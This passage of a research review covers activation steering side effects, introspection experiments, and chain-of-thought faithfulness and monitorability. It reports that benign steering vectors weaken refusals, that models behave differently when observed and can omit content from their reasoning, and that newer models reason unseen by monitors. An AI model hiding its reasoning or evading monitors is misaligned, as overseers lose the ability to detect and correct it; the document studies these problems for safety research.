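Adding A's vector raises both scores by 1. Adding B's vector raises B's score by 3 but lowers A's by 1. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.45 in either order, so someone using it to predict side effects would wrongly expect each vector to promote the other behaviour.

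Across the three models, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on held-out behaviours. The best of several corrected versions explained 23%, but which version was best varied by model.

### Forecasts from unsteered runs

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model and copied the activations at two layers: the one where they would add a vector, and one a few layers later. From these they fitted a linear map W, which predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and a probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is:

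predicted effect = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

The forecast is read-only because it uses only activations copied from unsteered runs. It represents the steered behaviour with a vector and the affected behaviour with a probe, so its sign can change when the two behaviours swap roles.

When Ong and colleagues tested the forecast for a vector, they used none of that vector's measured side effects to tune the method. The forecasts' rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.35–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for ordinary cosine similarity. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect forecast to about 0.83–0.91. These figures cover only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Over all 67 behaviours, the forecasts' correlation fell to 0.22–0.30.

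Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ordinary cosine similarity got 66–75% on its own top tenth, and a matched comparison did not distinguish the two methods. The new method has clearer advantages in ranking side effects and in covering behaviours that have no working steering vector. Ranking behaviours by how much they had moved under other vectors was better than either method at finding the largest effects, but it requires steering the model first.

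Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues actually steered the model and applied the same probes to the resulting change, the correlation was still only 0.33–0.45. Refitting the readout to steered activations raised it to 0.65–0.70, so those activations contained much more information about side effects than the original probes could extract. The probes were trained on natural activations, and steering may have moved the model outside the range of those activations.

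### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

A steering vector built without any harmful data can still weaken a model's refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) took three older models from the Llama and Gemma families and tested vectors that developers might plausibly use. One vector made the model more compliant with ordinary requests, and another encouraged answers in JSON. Both worked as intended. In Gemma-7B, for instance, the first cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the rate of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

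Both vectors also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect was stronger under automated attacks that repeatedly reworded a request, some of which succeeded nearly 99% of the time. Xiong and colleagues traced this to the first few tokens of the answer. Safety training makes a model likely to open with a refusal, while the steering vectors make an agreeable or structured opening more likely, and each later token continues from that opening. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moved the internal representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones.

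Li and colleagues show that steering can also strengthen refusal. They steered six models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. Under simple attacks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by as much as 57 percentage points for some traits and fell by as much as 50 for others. Without an attack, the changes were usually below 15 points. The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's meaning. For example, steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made the models refuse more.

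Li and colleagues computed a *refusal direction*, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and measured each steering vector's cosine similarity to it. This similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected one kind of attack in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction also reduced the vector's effect on the attacks.

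Ong and colleagues found almost no such relationship on Gemma-3-4B, where the correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal ranged from 0.01 to 0.24 across three versions of the test. They scored refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts, whereas Li and colleagues counted successful attacks. Judging by their p-values, Li and colleagues also fitted each line to only about nine vectors, and they did not test it on new ones. Similarity to the refusal direction may well be a useful warning for a particular model and attack, but low similarity is not enough to call a vector safe.

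### Why knowledge benchmarks can stay the same

Steered models often keep most of their accuracy on tests of knowledge. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, steered four models towards complying with harmful requests and tested them on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. Methods that rotate the activation and preserve its length kept accuracy close to that of the unsteered models. Plain vector addition reduced accuracy more. On Gemma-2-9B, it caused a 10–20% drop at a steering success rate of 30–40%.

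Benchmark scores can stay stable despite the widespread side effects that Ong and colleagues found, because a multiple-choice benchmark records only whether the model chose the right option. In the two-number network, steering could lower the probability of "yes" from 0.731 to 0.55, and the score would not change because "yes" would still be the most likely answer. Most of the 67 behaviours also concern how a model writes its answer, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

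Refusal can change for a similar reason. A model may give the correct answer to a history question a much higher probability than any other answer, but be about equally likely to refuse or comply with a harmful request. A vector too weak to change the history answer could then change whether the model refuses. MMLU tests whether a steered model has kept its knowledge, so a developer who runs it still needs to test refusals separately.

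### COAST's less disruptive push

Nguyen and colleagues also propose a method called COAST, which looks for the least disruptive way to achieve a given amount of steering. It first scales the activation h and the steering direction d to length 1. It then looks for a new activation x, also of length 1, that satisfies d · x = α, where α is the desired cosine similarity with the steering direction. Many activations meet this condition, and COAST chooses the one that minimises:

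collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. It penalizes changes more along directions in which ordinary activations are large. The software then restores the activation's original length.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the steering direction is (0, 0, 1) and the target similarity is 0.6, so the third number must become 0.6. The shortest rotation, known as Slerp, gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). Now suppose that changes to the first number are penalized four times as heavily as equal changes to the second. COAST would give about (0.55, 0.58, 0.6), which changes the first number less and the second more than Slerp does. The total penalty for changing those two numbers falls from 0.083 to 0.058. If every direction were penalized equally, COAST and Slerp would give the same answer.

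At the same rate of steering success, COAST's accuracy on the benchmarks was up to 20% higher than that of plain vector addition. Compared with Slerp, the improvement was small and inconsistent:

| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Benchmark accuracy, Slerp | Benchmark accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
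| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Most of the benefit over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which Slerp also does. COAST's clearest gain over Slerp was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher on all four models. COAST slowed generation by 0.9–4.0% compared with an unsteered model.

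Nguyen and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell as their measure of collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on Qwen2.5-14B. Steering strength may explain part of this relationship, because stronger steering both increases the damage and lowers accuracy. They did not measure a broad set of behaviours, as Ong and colleagues did, so it is unknown whether COAST would reduce side effects on those behaviours.

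### Models trained to notice steering

Safety researchers sometimes steer a model to see how it would behave in other circumstances. They usually assume that the model cannot detect the steering. If it could, it might behave differently because it noticed the steering.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report whether someone had added a concept vector to their activations, and to name the concept. The training data also included runs with no added vector, runs with random vectors, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. Before training, the models detected between 0% and 8% of vectors. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from training and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. The weakest model detected 43.3%. In the main test, no model reported a concept vector when none had been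 added.

This ability was fairly specific to the kind of vector used in training. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors in other ways, Gemma 2 9B detected 64–96% of those whose cosine similarity to the training kind was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. The model's layers gradually rotated different concept vectors towards one shared direction, which the model had learned to report. Adding the predicted result of this rotation directly at the last layer made a detection report as likely as ordinary steering did.

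The trained models were also easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors to push five of them towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. The vectors succeeded 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often in each trained model than in its original version, partly because strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, which didn't count as the targeted wrong answer. On Qwen 2.5 32B, 55% of the original model's responses were incoherent at the highest strength. The trained version stayed fluent and gave the targeted wrong answer more often.

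The training had side effects of its own. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. Gemma's scores fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K. The greater susceptibility to steering may therefore come from the retraining in general, so it is not clear evidence that noticing a vector makes a model more vulnerable to it.

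### Injected concepts and the bias towards "yes"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can notice an added vector without such training. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic first published them in 2025. Lindsey obtained a vector for a word by taking the model's activations when asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, since otherwise the model might have inferred the injection from its own text.

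Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Random vectors worked less well, leading to reported detections in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much larger size.

These results could occur without the model recognising anything, if an injected vector made "yes" a more likely answer to any question and separately made the concept's name more likely. Lindsey tested this explanation by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

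*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a similar test on small models with a different result. The control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, had obvious negative answers. Injection raised the logit for "yes" on these questions enough to account for the entire rise on the question about injected thoughts.

The difference between counting answers and measuring logits may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose an injection raises the "yes" logit by 2 relative to the "no" logit on every question. If "yes" starts 1 below "no", its probability rises from 27% to 73%. If it starts 10 below, its probability stays under 0.1%. A control that counts answers to easy questions could therefore miss a general bias towards "yes".

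Other evidence counts against a general bias in some models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen and Llama on 20 factual and personal questions. Of the questions each model normally answered "no", only one showed a noticeable rise in "yes" answers, to 22.7% in one model and 11.2% in the other. They also decoded intermediate activations and found that steering favoured "no" on these questions.

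In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. They removed the injected vector before asking about it, so any remaining influence could only come through what the vector had left in the cache. The probability of "yes" rose by up to 39.1 percentage points on questions about the injection and changed by less than 0.2 points on questions with obvious answers. But it changed by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions, which the model often got wrong. In several conditions, it changed more on these than on questions about the injection. The vectors may therefore most affect answers the model is unsure about.

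One of Lindsey's own results fits this explanation. When the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injected concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Lindsey judged that only 2 of the 50 responses suggested introspective awareness. A bias towards "yes" seems to explain the reports from the small models. The evidence for Claude is stronger but still open to this objection. Control questions that the model is nearly undecided about would be a better test than easy ones.

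### Interventions that models fail to report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, published in August 2026, asked eight models whether their computation had changed. The models had not been trained to detect such changes, and they were asked in sham runs as well as in runs with altered activations. The alterations did not involve concept vectors.

None of the eight models reliably distinguished altered runs from sham ones. The most precise estimate comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which gave an AUROC of about 0.5007 (chance is 0.5). Qwen reported no change on essentially every trial. In the eight-model comparison, Mistral reported a change on 94.9% of altered runs but also on 89.5% of sham runs, so the first figure alone would greatly overstate its ability to detect alterations.

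The activations contained information about whether a run had been altered. A linear probe at the altered layer identified interventions with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes at later layers made no errors on the held-out examples. A version of Qwen fine-tuned for the task also classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. Without this fine-tuning, Qwen gave the same answer on altered and sham runs, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on sham runs.

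These models had at most 15 billion parameters, and zeroing an activation doesn't add a concept for the model to name, so the result doesn't contradict the Claude experiments. But it does mean that a model's denial is poor evidence that its activations are unaltered, since a probe could detect changes that the model failed to report.

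## Asking a model to reason aloud

Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it to explain itself, without access to its activations or weights. *Elicited reasoning* is step-by-step text that the model writes only because it was asked to. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that this text, known as a chain of thought, often made answers more accurate, and Kojima and colleagues showed that the phrase "Let's think step by step" was enough to produce it. Since asking for reasoning can improve the model's answers, it also changes the run it was meant to explain.

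### An average over possible texts

Written reasoning can change the answer because it enters the context first. If x is the question, c a reasoning text and y the answer, the probability that the model writes both is, as Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, set out token by token:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Adding this up over every text the model might write gives the probability of an answer after reasoning:

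p(y after reasoning) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | x, c), summed over all texts c

This is the answer's probability averaged over the possible texts, and it need not equal p(y | x), the probability of the same answer when the model answers at once. In ordinary probability, averaging over an intermediate variable gives back the original figure, but that rule doesn't apply here because the answer follows the question directly in one case and follows the reasoning in the other. The network computes the two probabilities in separate forward passes, and nothing in its architecture makes them equal.

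Suppose a model that answers directly gives answer A with probability 0.6. When someone asks it to reason first, it writes one of two equally likely texts. The probability of A is 0.9 after the first text and 0.1 after the second. The overall probability of A with reasoning is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0.6 without it.

A researcher who compares only averages would miss most of the reasoning's effect on individual runs. The average probability changes only from 0.6 to 0.5, and the KL divergence between the direct answers and the averaged ones is 0.020 nats. But no single run has a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the direct answer is 0.31 nats after the first text and 0.75 nats after the second.

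Counting changed answers can mislead in the other direction. If the software samples every answer, a direct answer and a reasoned one will differ 50% of the time in this example. But two direct answers will also differ 48% of the time, so nearly all of the apparent flips are sampling noise. If the software instead takes the most likely answer each time, direct runs always give A, and the second text always changes the answer to B. Reasoning then flips the answer in half of all runs, with no sampling noise.

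### Where accuracy rises and falls

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with two instructions, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K, from GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions) and from a logic task in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) about the order of three objects. The table shows accuracy for direct answers, then for reasoned ones:

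| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | Logic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% → 79.3% | 28.7% → 20.7% | 50.8% → 77.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% → 96.1% | 41.9% → 19.7% | 94.0% → 100.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% → 59.7% | 26.7% → 15.6% | 39.6% → 82.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% → 61.1% | 32.8% → 18.8% | 83.2% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% → 78.1% | 30.8% → 26.2% | 59.6% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% → 92.7% | 32.3% → 24.4% | 86.4% → 95.2% |

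On GSM8K, reasoning turned at least a quarter of each model's answers from wrong to right, and about three-quarters of Gemma-3-12B's. But accuracy totals give only a range for how many answers changed. Llama-3.3-70B got every answer right on the logic task when it reasoned, so reasoning must have corrected exactly 6% of its answers and spoiled none. For Gemma-3-4B on the same task, anywhere from 9.6% to 90.4% of answers could have switched between right and wrong.

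The drop in GPQA scores was probably caused by truncated responses rather than bad reasoning. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25%, and five of the six models scored below that after reasoning. The two Qwen models' texts averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests that a 512-token limit cut many of them off before they reached an answer. If so, the result is weak evidence about scientific reasoning, but it does show that asking a model to reason aloud can leave it too few tokens to answer.

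He and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on the wording of the request. They kept the instruction to answer directly and steered one or a few SAE features as the model generated its first token, leaving the SAE's error term in place. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote 83 tokens on average instead of 17, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason. Most of the change in its answers therefore seems to come from the text it writes afterward.

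Reasoning can also make answers worse without any cut-off. Ferreira and colleagues trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to answer either directly or after short reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 25.5% to 61.9% on GSM8K but lowered it from 68.3% to 62.9% on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions.

They then added a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. On ECQA, this raised the direct model's accuracy by 6.7 points and the reasoning model's by 23.5. On GSM8K, it raised the direct model's accuracy by 22.0 points and lowered the reasoning model's by 3.2. The user's suggestion therefore affected the two models differently, which matters to anyone who elicits reasoning to study such influences. Ferreira and colleagues trained the two models separately, so part of the difference may come from the weights rather than the reasoning.

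### When a false step changes the answer

Comparing direct and reasoned answers shows the effect of the whole text. In a study published in September 2026, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested single steps instead. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps and then:

1. put an error into one step, such as a wrong number or a false claim
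2. deleted everything after that step
3. made the model continue from there

The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the last of these happened:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

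Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for them. The tasks aren't quite comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers on GSM8K but inserted false claims elsewhere, so they ran two extra tests on Gemma. False claims on GSM8K led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, while wrong numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic did so in 64.5%. Within MMLU, where the format and type of edit stayed the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason, followed errors much less often.

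The BBH figures are probably too high. When two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they judged that it had followed the error in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The software had marked some correct answers wrong. The order of the three datasets stayed the same after the correction.

The results of He and colleagues give reason to doubt Jia and Mu's claim that reasoning is "decorative" on easy tasks because the answer usually survives an error in it. Gemma-3-12B, a somewhat larger and newer model than the one Jia and Mu tested, solved 92.7% of GSM8K problems with written steps and only 18.2% without them, so it relies heavily on the steps as a whole. The answer more likely survives because the question and the earlier, correct steps remain in the context, and a model that finds the problem easy can use them to recover from one bad line.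 GPT-2's backup heads similarly make up for missing name movers. Errors placed a quarter of the way through the reasoning also spoiled more answers (33.5%) than errors three-quarters of the way through (22.5%), although part of this is because an early error leaves more steps to go wrong.

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is edited, that is evidence that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning only if the edit should have changed the answer. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, found that more than half of the edits in an existing set of such tests were too weak to call for a different answer. In one example, the reasoning is that sandals are for warm weather, that snow is cold and slippery, and that sandals in snow would leave your feet cold and wet. The edit changes the snow to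 warm and sticky but leaves the last step unchanged, so the text still supports the original answer. Le and colleagues did not rate the edits that Jia and Mu used, but in those edits the size of a numerical error made little difference.

Tests of this kind measure whether the answer depends on the text, but they can't show whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer. Jia and Mu don't claim that it does.

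### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

A popular test of whether reasoning is honest adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the professor, researchers usually call the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that three small models failed this test at least 80% of the time. They argue that the test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one.

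To see whether the reasoning had any part in the switch, they separated two routes by which the hint could act. Let x be the plain question and x′ the question with the hint, and let c and c′ be the reasoning the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

- direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is how much p changes when the model sees the hint next to reasoning it wrote without one. The indirect effect is how much p changes when the model sees the reasoning the hint led to, but not the hint itself. For example, if p is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with the hint alone and 0.35 with the new reasoning alone, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.25.

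Zaman and Srivastava used only reasoning that a language model judge had classified as not mentioning the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was still clearly different from zero for all three models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when the answer appeared in a metadata tag, but the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option. In Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written under the metadata hint even lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

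The text can therefore carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, perhaps by offering arguments for the hinted option. This supports the view that written reasoning is a cause of the answer, but it makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor, who would see an ordinary argument and no sign of what prompted it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026) separates *influence*, or why a model gave an answer, from *process*, or the steps it took. A text can describe the steps accurately and still omit the influence.

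Two problems call for caution about the indirect effect. First, the judge was inaccurate. Only 36% of the texts it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the texts that mentioned it, so some of the texts it classified as not mentioning the hint must have done so. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. Second, reasoning often ends by stating an answer, and a model that merely copied that answer would also show an indirect effect.

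Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many texts for each question. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor was close to 90%, but it stayed below 50% for the other two models. For the other kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference. They take the increase with more samples as a sign that the model had left the hint out for brevity. But each sample is a separate run with its own text and its own answer probability, so a mention in the sixteenth run is only indirect evidence about the first.

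### Forcing an answer through its explanation

A direct effect is possible because the answer's tokens can attend to the question as well as to the reasoning. An attention mask can block that route. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, describe one for a model that comments on positions in the board game Go and then states who is winning:

| | Board | Explanation | Claim |
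|---|---|---|---|
| **Board attends to** | earlier board tokens | no | no |
| **Explanation attends to** | yes | earlier explanation tokens | no |
| **Claim attends to** | no | yes | no |

The mask for a one-way reader keeps the explanation from affecting the run. This mask instead makes the claim depend on the explanation, so a model that normally reads its answer off the board has to compute it differently. Anything we learn from the explanation is therefore about the masked run.

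The mask also limits which positions the claim can attend to, but the claim can read more than the words at those positions. Explanation tokens attend to the board, so their keys and values can hold facts about the board that the words never mention, and the claim could depend entirely on those facts. To rule this out, a developer would have to copy the words of the explanation into a fresh run without the board in its input. Even then, a model trained this way could use words with private meanings, as in the earlier example of an explainer that swaps "cat" and "dog".

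In a separate experiment without the mask, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained small models to describe computer programs, and trained the activations at the description's tokens to predict facts about the program. These predictions were correct about 98.6% of the time. Given a program for selection sort, one model correctly tagged its running time as proportional to the square of the list's length, but its prose described adding up a list in a single pass. The prose gave the right running time in only about 18% of cases, less than the 33% expected from guessing. The training data deliberately paired programs with the wrong descriptions, so this failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary models. But the experiment shows that a probe on an explanation's activations can score almost perfectly while the explanation is wrong.

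### Before the answer, after it, or in a copy

An auditor who wants an explanation can ask for it at three points:

| When the model explains | Answers it can alter | Computation it describes, if accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Before answering | This answer and later ones | A run that includes the explanation |
| Afterwards, in the same conversation | Later answers only | The finished run, as described by a new one |
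| Afterwards, in a copy that the software then discards | None in the original conversation | The finished run, as described by a new one |

Once the answer is complete, the software copies the conversation, adds the request for an explanation to the copy, records the explanation, and deletes the copy and its cache. Developers can also switch on an adapter in the copy, as when an "honest persona" reviews finished answers.

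Given the same wording and random seed, the model would generate the same explanation in the copy as in the original conversation, because it processes the same tokens and cached states. Discarding the explanation afterward therefore does not reduce accuracy. The only reason to leave it in the conversation is to let it affect what comes next.

There is more reason to expect an explanation to be accurate when the model writes it before the answer, because the answer can then depend on it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that the order made little practical difference. The study gave language model judges a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, and asked them to predict the model's answer to an altered question, first without an explanation and then with one. Explanations written before the answer raised a weaker judge's accuracy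 by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and those written afterwards raised it by 31.5. For a stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points.

An auditor who only wants to predict a model's behaviour can therefore ask for an explanation after the model has answered, which leaves the answer unchanged. But an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model reached its answer. If an explanation states that cheetahs can run at 100 kilometres an hour, a judge can guess what the model will say about cheetahs and sports cars, whether or not the model used that fact in its original answer. The models that wrote the explanations were also fairly old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B).

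Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. In a 2011 review of 94 studies, Fox, Ericsson and Best found that saying one's thoughts aloud had almost no effect on performance, while having to explain or describe them improved it. Asking a model for its reasoning is closer to asking people to explain their thoughts, because a model that would have answered in one token has no inner speech to report.

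### Requests for confidence and signs of an observer

Asking for a confidence score, such as a rating from 0 to 100, can also change an answer if the model reads the request before answering. For short answers, a read-only alternative is to record the probability the model gave to the answer's token. The logit margin that Oldfield and colleagues used is a measure of this kind.

After reasoning, however, that probability applies only to the one text the model sampled. In the earlier example, half of the runs end with A at 0.9 and the other half with B at 0.9. Each run looks confident, although the model is evenly split between the two answers. Detecting the split requires sampling several texts, each in a new run.

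Telling a model that someone will read its reasoning also adds text to the context, which can change the run whether or not anyone reads the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being observed, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its December 2026 findings. OpenAI has warned that monitoring would become less reliable if models learned to reshape their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

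AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and it is unknown how often models do this unprompted. An auditor can at least avoid adding such instructions. A monitor that reads the text without being mentioned in the context does not change the run.

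### Models that reason without being asked

Developers now train many models, such as GPT-5 Thinking, to write out a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading this text could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The text is part of the native run, because the model would have written it with no monitor present. Copying it to a monitor changes the run no more than copying an activation does.

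The same words can therefore be native in one setting and elicited in another. For example, Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. If a company runs a Qwen3 model with thinking off and an auditor switches it on to see how the model reaches its decisions, the auditor is studying a different run from the one customers get. An explanation requested after native reasoning is also elicited, even if it closely resembles that reasoning.

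Reading the reasoning a model produces unprompted doesn't disturb the model, but the text may leave out what the monitor needs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called such reasoning a useful but imperfect source of information that changes in how models are developed could destroy. By December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

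One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. AISI had models answer competition mathematics problems without written working. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6 minutes. Models used to write out long working for problems of that length, but one can now solve them within its forward passes.

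OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examines what affects two imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor: how well it reasons without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control what it writes. Unwritten reasoning improved as base models got better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction is associated with more unwritten reasoning.

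According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Developers can try to reverse this by training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output, but any such training changes the model's weights.

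Asking a capable model to write more is unlikely to solve the problem. If it can already solve a task without writing, the extra text changes the context but doesn't have to contain the steps the model would have used. Jia and Mu's results suggest that an answer depends most on its written steps when the task is near the limit of the model's ability. As models improve, fewer tasks will be near that limit, though Jia and Mu tested only models with at most 9 billion parameters.

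Activations can provide some of the information that written reasoning leaves out. Ferreira and colleagues trained monitors to detect whether a hint had changed a model's answer. On mathematics problems, monitors that read the written reasoning did as well as a probe on the answer's activations, because the written calculation often led to a different number from the model's final answer. Such clear mismatches are rare on common-sense questions, since a model can make a plausible case for several answers. Across both tasks, the probe was the most consistent monitor, and it also worked on models that had written no reasoning.

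## Measurements that retrain the network

Some researchers test whether a network encodes a quantity, such as the force on a planet, by fine-tuning the network on a few labelled examples and checking how well it predicts that quantity in other cases. If it predicts well, it may have encoded the quantity before fine-tuning or learned it from the examples, and if it predicts badly, the fine-tuning may have damaged an encoding that was already there.

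### What the training is allowed to change

| Method | What training changes | Native run afterwards | What else could explain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readout on frozen weights | A separate function outside the network | Unchanged | The readout computed the answer itself |
| Detachable adapter | Added matrices inside the network | Unchanged while the adapter is off | The adapter learned the task |
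| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Lost, unless someone saved the old weights | The network learned the task |

Full fine-tuning can change a network even when its activations already contained the answer. Suppose we want to know whether the activation (2, 1) contains the sum of its numbers. A readout with weights (1, 1) gives the correct answer, 3. But a new readout starts with random weights, say (0.5, −0.5), which give 0.5. If the network is frozen, training can only correct this error by changing the readout, while full fine-tuning can also change the network.

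In full fine-tuning, the error also changes the network. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to the activation is (0.5 − 3) × (0.5, −0.5) = (−1.25, 1.25). A weight update that moves the activation by a tenth of this gradient, in the opposite direction, gives (2.125, 0.875). The readout's answer improves slightly, to 0.625, but the true sum is still 3. The network's probability of "yes" also rises from its original 0.731 to 0.777, purely because of the readout's random starting weights.

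An adapter leaves the original weights intact, but a large enough one can learn a task from scratch. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how much generalizable information the weights absorb during fine-tuning. Bringing out an existing ability should take far fewer bits than teaching a new one, though so far the evidence comes from toy models. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning can do either, so knowing the training method isn't enough to tell which one happened.

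### Does an orbit predictor contain Newton's law?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on planets in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data, but its force predictions were poor.

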